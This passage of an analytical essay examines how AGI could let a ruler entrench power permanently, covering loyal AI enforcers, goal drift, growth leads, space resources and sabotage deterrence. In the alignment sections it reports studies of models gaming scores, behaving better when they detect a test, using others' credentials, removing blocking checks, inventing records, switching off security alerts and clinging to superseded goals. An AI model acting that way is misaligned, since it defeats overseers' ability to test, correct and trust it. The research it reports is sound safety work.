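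Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that constantly resetting and testing the machines might be a moral catastrophe if they have experiences that matter morally, but a ruler who didn't care could still do it.

### A constitution that enforces itself

MacAskill's Forethought essay combines most of these methods in one example. A global hegemon wants to preserve a complicated constitution indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal. The hegemon then either lets the AGI run the country or builds every military and police machine to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. Those machines also stop anyone from building an army with other loyalties. The hegemon stores copies of the AGI in several places and regularly reloads the original to check that the working versions haven't diverged from it.

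MacAskill compares this last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. This would have been difficult with the real Madison and Hamilton. In 1791 Hamilton argued that the new Constitution allowed Congress to set up a national bank, and Madison disagreed. But in 1816 Madison, by then president, signed the charter of a second national bank, having concluded that years of practice and public acceptance had settled the question.

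A copy of Madison from 1791 would have ruled against a national bank, and a copy from 1816 would have allowed it. Some people would call the change value drift, and others would call it learning. The technology can preserve either Madison, but the founder has to decide which one to keep and how much weight to give later practice. The emergency president would face the same choice about himself, because he might have promised to obey the law when he took office and come to despise it by the end of his second year.

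MacAskill thinks two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that the other's military machines would obey it.

AI companies already train models on written principles. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. It wants Claude to apply the constitution's broad principles to situations that nobody foresaw, with strict rules for a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour. Like MacAskill's AGI, Claude is supposed to understand the purpose of its rules. But the constitution governs an AI model rather than a country, and Anthropic can rewrite it.

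### Keeping the ruler, or making people like him

The president might prefer to stay in charge himself. Sandberg estimates that ending ageing would give the average dictator only four more years, but his estimate concerns rulers whom other people could remove. For a ruler with loyal machines, ageing might be the main danger left. MacAskill adds that a longer life would give even a purely selfish ruler a reason to plan centuries ahead.

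Copying the ruler would also let him hold many posts at once. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

Stalin may be a poor choice of mind to imitate. Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a human mind might come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. Copies of Stalin might also distrust one another, since each would remember having his colleagues killed. An AGI that shared his politics but did not want to be in charge would be a safer official, but it would not imitate him very closely.

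A ruler could also choose what his successors and subjects want. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, and he thinks parents might eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator who designed his population to support him wouldn't need to spy on it. The same power could stop moral change in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If morality advances in a similar way, parents who made sure their children agreed with them would end that progress.

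Finally, people might learn to make their own beliefs and desires permanent. MacAskill gives the examples of a religious zealot who makes himself unable to doubt his religion and a party member who proves his devotion by making it irreversible. Someone who chose to want to obey a certain teacher, and to want to keep wanting it, would have no reason to undo the change. A ruler could make his desire for power permanent, so that he never lost the resolve to keep ruling. But he would have to be careful about which beliefs he made permanent, because he would be easy to overthrow if he couldn't stop believing that his guards were loyal.

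| Route | What it would require | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | Treatments that stop or reverse ageing | No proven treatment; the record lifespan, 122 years, dates from 1997 |
| Emulating the ruler's brain | A detailed scan and an understanding of how each part works | A wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons; a human brain has about 86 billion |
| AI imitation of the ruler | Extensive records of him, and AI that can work out how he would judge new cases | Chatbots that copy a person's style and many of his opinions |
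| Designed AI officials | Reliable alignment | Training that shapes a model's behaviour but doesn't guarantee it |
| Designed children | Control over how genes and upbringing affect loyalty | Schools and propaganda; no way to select for political views |
| Fixed beliefs | Precise changes to neurons, or to an AI's internal settings | Nothing precise for people; retraining for AI, often with side effects |

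Designed AI officials are the closest to existing and are also what the constitution would need. The other routes mostly depend on AGI speeding up research into biology and the brain, so the president might have to survive for some time after AGI arrives to use them.

### How sure Finnveden and colleagues are

Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption "solid", but they are somewhat less certain that people could align AGI with an institution's goals and keep it aligned. They know of no credible objection to total stability, though they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

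They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. To remain stable for trillions of years, it would also have to travel through space, survive unpredictable physical events, and perhaps meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

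These are judgements about what people could do with AGI and enough effort, and Finnveden and colleagues don't estimate how likely anyone is to do it. The claim they are most confident in also fits the emergency president badly. A regime that rules the whole world can stagnate because it has no rivals to overtake it. If the president rules only one country, stagnation could let his rivals overtake him, so his machines would have to keep learning, and Finnveden and colleagues are less confident in that part of the argument.

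### Whether anyone can align the machines

If nobody solves alignment, the AI systems in the president's ministries and army will probably end up ruling in his place. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the problem, because human-level AI would be enough and its goals would only have to be close to the founder's. A dominant institution could also ban unaligned AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive without losing to faster, cheaper rivals. The president doesn't have this advantage while other countries are building AI as quickly as they can.

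Today's models vary greatly in how well they keep to the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports how often the security company Gray Swan found models pursuing a high score instead of doing what the task was meant to achieve. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

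Even the best of these figures would mean about eight failures in every thousand tasks, and some of an AI palace guard's tasks would be important. Finnveden and colleagues count a system as aligned only if its failures are honest mistakes rather than deliberate attempts to undermine the institution. Cheating on a test falls somewhere between the two, because the model knowingly pursues something other than what its owner wanted but is not plotting a coup.

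Low scores may also be misleading. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a guard that behaves well in a simulated coup might behave worse in a real one.

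Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling a model only that it was in a test didn't change its performance significantly, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance a great deal.

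Better tests might solve part of the problem. The Decoder describes safety tests that researchers built from real conversations. When asked whether it was being tested, a model recognised standard safety tests at least 98.9% of the time. It mistook real conversations for tests only 5.4% of the time, and it identified the new tests at a similarly low rate. This is evidence that testers can hide what they are doing. But Infobae reports that each generation of models is better at spotting tests, and that small inconsistencies can give away even a simulation based on real conversations. The president's testers would therefore have to keep improving their tests indefinitely.

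OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes adversarial auditing, in which AI agents search for faults in other models. Infobae reports that these audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records. In another case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. The agent, which may have been trying to obey, decided that this covered security alerts and switched them off. A police machine that misread an instruction in the same way could let a coup succeed without being disloyal.

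Finnveden and colleagues expect people to solve the easier version of alignment with enough time and investment, and these results don't rule that out. But the president may not have much time. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reports that OpenAI does not think the industry has solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. If AGI arrives in 2028, researchers would have to get much better at alignment within two years for the president to have loyal machines by then. Otherwise, he would have to keep power by other means while he waited for them.

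### Whether goals survive learning

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) found that every AI agent tested tended to stray from its goal during long tasks under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) used the same simulated stock market, in which an agent has to maximise profit while messages urge it to cut emissions instead. Over thirty steps, the newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

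The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several of them continued its mistakes, and across all the experiments only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. The president's institution would have a similar weakness. It could replace a corrupted official with a fresh copy, but the copy would have to read the official's files to do the job. To be safe, the institution would have to reset the records as well as the machines, and it would lose some of what the machines had learned.

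In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed an agent's official goal halfway through. Two of the models consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A founder who wants permanence might welcome this, but it could also stop him from changing the goal himself.

Those agents were only reading new information. Retraining changes the model itself and can shift its values more deeply. In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on apparently neutral material about subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law, and found that the models' measured values shifted. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, a 2026 paper on keeping models safe during repeated retraining, suggests that retraining may inherently weaken safety training, since even harmless data can have this effect.

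A shift in a model's dispositions can also be hard to see in its behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to questions about self-interest and harmful requests hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With the reasoning switched off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Readings of its internal state showed the shift all along. Kaplan used two small models and caused the drift deliberately, so the result may not apply to AGI, but it supports the argument that an institution should examine its machines' internal states as well as test their behaviour.

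Hanson used firms, nations and software to argue that immortality doesn't keep values stable, and his objection applies to these machines too. In the same post on Overcoming Bias, he sees many good reasons to doubt that an AGI's values would sit in a separate module that learning never touches, which would make the problem easy.

Recent evidence mostly supports his view of modules, although Chen and colleagues did build a small one. They froze the model that held the knowledge and trained a second model to rewrite its answers to fit a chosen set of values. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the rewritten answers scored 0.71, compared with 0.67 for the same kind of model without the training. The improvement is small, and rewriting an answer is much easier than giving an AGI a permanent goal.

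But Finnveden and colleagues propose resets and supervision precisely because an AGI's values may be mixed up with everything else it knows, rather than held in separate modules. Hanson's comparison with firms is also weaker than it looks. A commenter on his post blamed the decay of firms partly on founders leaving and companies losing their secrets. An institution that can restart its founder and copy its files perfectly could avoid both.

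The comparison with software is harder to answer. Old programs usually stop working because the computers and other programs around them have changed, even though the file itself is intact. An AGI judge from 2030 might have the same trouble in 2130. Before it could rule on anything, other machines would have to explain a century of history to it, and those machines would have learned a great deal and might have drifted. The institution could compare many different explanations, or it could stop the world from changing so much. Hanson is right that immortality alone wouldn't preserve a ruler's values. A regime might still preserve them if it controlled the pace of change, but this would be much harder if it had to keep up with rivals.

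### The American founders

None of this technology works only for dictators. It could also preserve the liberal values of the American founders, as MacAskill suggests.

The American founders tried to make some rules permanent only by writing them into the Constitution. Article V, which sets out how to amend the Constitution, bars any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. That rule has lasted more than 230 years, and it is why Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has as many senators as California, with about 39 million. The same article protected the import of slaves from any amendment until 1808.

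An AGI that enforced the US Constitution exactly as its framers understood it in 1787 would have protected slavery, while one that enforced the amendment process would have let later generations abolish it, as they did in 1865. Finnveden and colleagues think it may be good for an institution to resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. An AGI could prevent revolutions and still allow elections, and some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from making worse values permanent.

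The emergency president would want AGI systems to obey him, but the legislature might already have put the police and the army under an AGI that enforced the constitution. The police and the army would then stop taking his orders on the day his three-year term ended.

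## How control of one country could become dominance over the world

If no such AGI stands in his way and the machines obey him, the president has little to fear from his own citizens. But other countries have their own armies and their own AI. They could invade, as the Allies invaded Germany, or leave his country alone and outgrow it. In 1793 the Qianlong emperor told a British envoy that China had no need of British goods. His dynasty still ruled China in 1842, but Britain had industrialised, and its steamships helped force his grandson to hand over Hong Kong and open five ports to trade.

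A regime can also weaken when people abroad live better than its subjects. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. AI officials wouldn't envy foreigners, so the contrast would threaten the president less than it threatened Soviet leaders. But if a daughter who had studied abroad succeeded him, she might decide that the foreign system was better.

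### Three ways to deal with other countries

The safest option for the president would be to dominate the world. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might need to control only very destructive weapons, travel to parts of space it doesn't govern, and possibly the spread of a few ideas. They also consider having an AI with human-level abilities watch each person all the time. In 2022 the chips to run one such AI cost roughly $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times world output. But they note that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If it fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 6% of today's world output, and they think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

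A ruler who can't dominate the world might still keep a fixed share of it under defence dominance. MacAskill's Forethought essay points out that even a fairly weak country could then hold out against a stronger one, so whoever owned something at the start could keep it indefinitely. Nuclear weapons already give some rulers a version of this. South Korea's economy is dozens of times larger than North Korea's, but the Kim family has ruled the North since 1948, and an invasion has looked even less attractive since it tested a bomb in 2006. (Chinese support and the artillery within range of Seoul help too.)

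But nuclear weapons deter an attack only if some of them would survive it and reach their targets. A rival with much better AI might learn to track every submarine and shoot down every missile. The president could let his economy fall behind, but he would have to keep up in any technology that threatened his deterrent. Defence dominance makes a permanent dictatorship in one country more likely but a world dictatorship less likely, because it would also protect his neighbours from him.

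The remaining option is a treaty that machines enforce. Ordinary treaties fail when one side stops wanting to keep them. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union agreed not to attack each other for ten years, but Germany invaded the Soviet Union twenty-two months later. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police machines to obey a treaty, so that neither government could use them for an attack that broke it. Finnveden and colleagues add that countries with different values could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise and give those systems the military power to enforce it.

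MacAskill thinks each country could in principle check the other's machines once people can read an AGI's goals from its internal workings. The inspectors would also need to know that they had seen every machine, because correctly certifying a million robots as loyal would achieve very little if the other country were building more in a hidden factory.

Both sides could gain a lot from such a treaty, since it would spare them wars and arms races. But it could also protect dictators. In 1849 Tsar Nicholas I sent an army to help the Austrian emperor crush a revolution in Hungary, but a few years later Austria sided with Russia's enemies in the Crimean War. If machines had enforced the two emperors' friendship, each could have relied permanently on the other's army against his own subjects. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, also by MacAskill, suggests that China might let the United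 States lead the development of superintelligence in return for a credible promise to share the benefits and respect Chinese sovereignty. He proposes this as a way to slow a dangerous race. But if machines enforced the promise for ever, the Communist Party would never again have to worry about American interference.

### How a small lead could widen

Of these options, only dominance gives a ruler more of the world than he already has, and he would need a large lead to achieve it. Under ordinary growth, a small lead stays small. If one country produces 10% more than another and both grow by 3% a year, the first will still produce 10% more in a century.

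AGI might change this because machines could do the work. A country could then spend its output on more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so that doubling the economy doubles the rate at which it grows. If Y₀ is the country's output at the start and k is a constant, its output after t years is

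Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose k is 1 and the leading country starts with an output of 1/10 while its rival starts with 1/11. Their outputs are then 1/(10 − t) and 1/(11 − t).

| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11 |

The rival reaches each level of output exactly one year after the leader. At first this delay hardly matters. By the end, the leader's output grows tenfold in less than a year, so the rival has less than a tenth as much.

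The formula gives an infinite output in year 10, which is impossible. Real growth would hit limits before then, because factories take time to build and supplies of energy and ore are finite. Suppose both economies stop growing when their output reaches 10. The leader gets there in year 9.9 and the rival in year 10.9, after which they are equal again. The leader therefore has one year of much greater strength in which to secure a lasting advantage. The emergency president faced the same problem at home with his three-year term.

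### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, examined whether one country could come to dominate the world without a war in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He considered whether the leader in AI could grow to produce more than 99% of the world's output without breaking international norms. He calls the post speculative, and he leaves out the possibility that other countries would attack the leader to stop it. He also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

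The model in the table ignores trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, but if the countries producing the other three-quarters traded freely with one another, they would in effect be one larger economy and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from about 1 to 3 now to 8 to 3, the American share would be 73%.) China could also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies are already past half if they act together.

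No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would shrink its economy. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half after it. If its economy then doubled every year, it would return to its earlier output in about nineteen months. A ruler might willingly accept that temporary loss to gain permanent dominance, or he might use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms.

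Davidson is more convinced by another objection, that countries that are behind can copy the leader. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had invented. AI companies reveal a lot just by selling their products, because rivals can train on a model's answers. Davidson says that when OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, a single published graph made similar systems much easier to build.

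Davidson expects AGI to spread for commercial reasons too. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by selling their AI to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany. German factories might then build the first advanced robots, which would build the next generation there. To stop this, the American government would have to block thousands of profitable sales. Davidson doubts that it would do so as things stand, because American companies compete with one another to sell their technology and shutting other democracies out of trade would conflict with many American values.

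A free country would probably lose its lead through trade. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might well make the effort to block the exports, since it would want dominance and could use obedient AI to control the economy. The emergency president could forbid the exports by decree, and he would control the courts that heard any exporter's complaint. The step from national to world dominance is therefore easier for a ruler who has already entrenched himself at home.

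Davidson also considers whether the winning bloc would split. If 51 people out of 100 outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first 51. But a single government can stop its own provinces from breaking away, so this is a bigger problem for an alliance than for the president.

Even a company might outgrow the rest of the world, although Davidson thinks this unlikely. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots, and these double every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Davidson estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, which is far too slow for this scenario. He later added that a company might by then have much better AI than his estimate assumed, which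 makes the scenario more plausible.

One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* argued in the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that Davidson had overestimated how easily other countries could copy the leader's technology. People need months or years to take apart a new product and learn to make it. If a country with superintelligent AI is progressing at a hundred times the normal speed, the product will be obsolete by then. Spying would also get harder, because no human employees would know the secrets. By the forecaster's figures, a six-month lead would be worth about fifty years of military technology, which might be enough for even a country as small as Israel to dominate the world.

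Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that it would speed up their copying. He accepted that they might still be too slow if they were six months behind during a very fast intelligence explosion. But if AI software then stopped improving while factories still needed years to expand, the followers would have time to catch up. They would also have things the leader needed. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it could wait six months and do business with the runner-up. His critic thought a superintelligent AI could hack ASML, bribe its staff or buy out its suppliers. Davidson and his critic never settled how quickly robots could build more robots, which probably matters more than anything else they discussed.

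### Taking the resources of space

A leading country whose rivals are about to catch up could use its remaining time ahead to claim the sun's energy in space, which they could not take back. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson points out that a country that took control of the rest would have more than 99.9% of the solar system's energy, and that it could do this without attacking anyone.

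He gives an example in which the United States reaches 90% of world output through faster growth. If everyone stays on Earth, American growth eventually runs into the limits of technology, and the other countries catch up. But if the United States claims 90% of the solar system while it still has 90% of world output, its lead becomes permanent, because the other countries will have only 10% of the energy even after they copy all its technology.

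It is less clear whether a country could take more than its share. A country that produced 60% of world output might get 60% of the solar system, or nearly all of it by arriving first. Other countries would have strong reason to resist if they expected this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but MacAskill says it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate it.

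Space may also be harder to hold than this suggests. Commenters on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* mention radiation and the difficulty of sending power between planets as reasons to doubt that one country would dominate the solar system for ever. One of them suspects that Earth has room for so much growth that the leader could win before anyone needed to go into space.

The first owner of a star system beyond our own might be very hard to remove. MacAskill estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. If defending a star system is easy, the initial division could last indefinitely. Countries could divide the stars by letting whoever arrives first keep them, by holding an auction, or by agreeing on some principle. Letting the first arrival keep them would favour the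 most powerful country, and an auction would favour the richest. A country under an ambitious dictator might be both.

The best case for defence dominance in space concerns wars between whole galaxies. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours describes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who concluded that the defender would have a large advantage. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way from the Andromeda galaxy. An attacker there would see where a target was 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam would take another 2.5 million years to get here. Anything that had moved unpredictably would be safe. Missiles can steer, but the defenders need only push them slightly off course. Invaders also have to slow down when they arrive. An extract in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that this takes a lot of energy because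 the ships must carry their own braking fuel, which also has to be accelerated at the start of the journey.

This helps only a civilisation that has already spread out and prepared. Wiblin says people on Earth are in the opposite position, since they all live on one planet with a predictable orbit. The first solar power stations and mines the president might build in space would also be vulnerable. Rivals could destroy them while they were few, so he might have to dominate those rivals on Earth before he could safely expand into space.

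### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had a temporary lead in a decisive technology. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. It also had the world's largest economy, which World War II had left nearly undamaged. Some people urged it to use its lead, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

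The United States gained lasting influence during its nuclear monopoly, through its alliances and its bases in Germany and Japan, but it didn't dominate the world. The Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe during the same period and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The monopoly achieved so little for several reasons, only some of which would apply to AGI.

America had only nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946 and about fifty by the middle of 1948, and a team of thirty-nine men needed more than two days to assemble one. This arsenal might have been enough to destroy many Soviet cities, but not to occupy the country or stop the Red Army from marching west. A country with AGI could copy the software almost immediately, but it would still have to build drones and robots. During the first months of its lead, it might therefore be in a position similar to America's in 1946.

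Having the bomb also didn't help anyone design a better one. American and Soviet weapons research both moved at the speed of human scientists and engineers. If AI does the research that improves AI, the leading country may improve its AI faster than its rivals can and get further ahead during its monopoly.

After the Second World War, American leaders and voters did not want to conquer anyone. The armed forces shrank from about twelve million people to about 1.5 million within two years. In 1946 the government proposed giving control of atomic energy to an international authority, on terms that the Soviet Union rejected. We can't count on similar restraint from a president who has just abolished his own term limit.

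The Soviet Union caught up with the United States on the atomic bomb partly by stealing. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave it the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for the first Soviet test was mid-1953, but the test took place the next month. The ruler of a country leading in AI could also underestimate how close a rival was, and he would probably act less urgently if he thought he had four years than if he knew he had weeks.

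The president would also face better-armed rivals. No other country could have retaliated against an American nuclear attack in 1946, but several could now. America's nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a lead doesn't automatically turn into dominance, but it is much weaker evidence about what a dictator would do with a lead that kept growing.

### How far ahead the leaders are

The leading AI developers are currently months ahead of their rivals. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. It also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. In hacking, which may matter more in a conflict,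 the front page of Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put this gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

Some researchers think the gap is smaller, and others think it is larger. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said it had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). This conflicts with Epoch's finding less than it seems to, because a few percentage points on a test can represent several months of work. But Stanford also says that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, which Epoch's index does not show. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concluded that public ones underestimate the gap for open models by almost a factor of two. With that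 correction, a gap of four months would become nearly eight. Counting the leading companies' unreleased models may widen it further.

The faster AI is progressing, the more a lead of a few months matters. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took five years, progress would be twenty times faster than normal. The table converts each gap into years of ordinary progress, at this twentyfold speed and at the hundredfold speed discussed on LessWrong. It assumes the followers stay the same number of months behind.

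| Gap | At normal speed | At 20 times normal speed | At 100 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 7 years | 33 years |
| 7 months | 7 months | 12 years | 58 years |
| 14 months | 14 months | 23 years | 117 years |

A twelve-year lead in weapons would be useful, but it probably wouldn't let anyone safely attack a nuclear power. A fifty-eight-year lead would be like having the stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad in 1991 against the biplanes of 1933. So the same seven-month gap could be a minor advantage or a decisive one, depending on how large a weapons lead it produced. The gap could also shrink if the followers copied the leader, or grow if the leader stopped releasing its models.

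Limited access to chips is one reason the followers might fall further behind. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and ASML has never been allowed to sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines. In the LessWrong discussion, the *AI 2027* forecaster conceded that Israel would soon lose its lead if the United States had more than ten times as much computing power.

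But export controls also show how hard it is for a government to hold back sales. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The chip supply chain also gives other countries some power over a US president. MacAskill points out that essential parts of it are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and that new factories are slow to build. A president who controlled the United States would have to keep these countries friendly or spend years replacing what they supply.

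Theft could close the gap faster than anything else. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up a terabyte or two and fit on a portable drive. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, and a jury later convicted him. A thief who took the weights of the best model would have an equally good model that day, but he would need his own chips to run it. If the leader's AI was improving itself quickly, he would also have to steal again every few months to keep up.

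### Whether rivals would sabotage a runaway project

Countries that can't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of how this would work. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that helped to prevent nuclear war. If any state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres.

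The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises why states have a reason to intervene if a rival tries to build superintelligence. If the rival controls the superintelligence, it could undermine their security, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The threat of intervention alone might be enough to deter the project.

Sabotage has delayed weapons programmes before. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. But in 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Hendrycks and his colleagues could answer that a Chinese bomb didn't threaten to make China supreme, whereas superintelligence might.

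*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no side would gain by changing only its own, and that MAIM's uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. The first claim is too strong, since every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if the players can act at random. But there may be no equilibrium in which everyone reliably holds back, because a country that successfully hides its AI project might win everything, whereas one that launches a nuclear attack expects to be destroyed in the retaliation.

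Hiding AI progress might not be very hard. Satellites can detect a new data centre, but not a better training method found by the researchers inside it. Rivals would have to guess when a project had become dangerous. If they struck too early, they could start a needless war, and if they waited too long, the leader's AI might already be able to protect itself.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics that states would threaten sabotage even if nobody had written a theory about it, because no superpower would accept a rival gaining an unbeatable lead. They think the right measures could make the situation more stable. Their argument is convincing about motives, but a country that wants to stop a rival's project may still be unable to find it in time.

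If sabotage delayed AGI by two years, an average ruler would have a 15% chance of losing power during the delay. But the president got his emergency powers because of a cyberattack, and another one would give him an excellent reason to ask to extend them.

### Dictatorships that are far behind

It therefore matters where a dictatorship arises. A ruler who controls one of the two or three countries near the front of AI development could end up dominating the world, or at least bargaining over how to divide it. A ruler whose country is years behind may be just as cruel and just as secure at home, but other people will decide what happens to the rest of the world, and perhaps to him.

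The dominant power might remove him or leave him alone. If it left him alone and the other countries kept growing, his share of the world's people and resources would shrink. A dictator who began with 1% of world output and never expanded would have about a hundred-thousandth of it after the rest of the world had grown a thousandfold. He could still keep his subjects, perhaps tens of millions of people, in misery for ever.

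A ruler whose country is behind can still be important. One who controlled Taiwan's chip factories would have far more influence than the size of Taiwan's economy suggests, and one with nuclear weapons could demand a place in any settlement. If the great powers then signed a treaty that guaranteed every existing government, and used machines to enforce it, they could make a minor dictator's rule permanent even though he had no hope of defeating them.

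## Would a ruler who could stay for ever choose to, and how likely is it

Loyal machines and treaties that enforce themselves would let the emergency president stay in power, but he would still have to want to, if only slightly. Each year he could carry on and still be free to resign the next, but if he resigned and regretted it, he would probably never get his power back. Carrying on would therefore look safer whenever he was unsure, and he could put off resigning for centuries without ever deciding to rule for ever.

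### Reasons to stay

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill asks why someone who has secured power for a short time wouldn't keep it a little longer. Power helps people protect almost anything they value, and if a president gives it up, somebody with other aims will take it. Because rulers have so often tried to hold on to power or impose an ideology, MacAskill thinks some people will probably try to control the far future once they can.

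Leaving office can also be dangerous. Nursultan Nazarbayev ruled Kazakhstan for nearly three decades and, according to 80,000 Hours, spent millions of dollars of public money on life extension. He resigned as president in 2019 but kept the chairmanship of the Security Council, which the law let him hold for life. His successor took it from him during mass protests in January 2022. British police arrested Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998, eight years after he gave up Chile's presidency. The emergency president could reasonably conclude that he would be safer in office.

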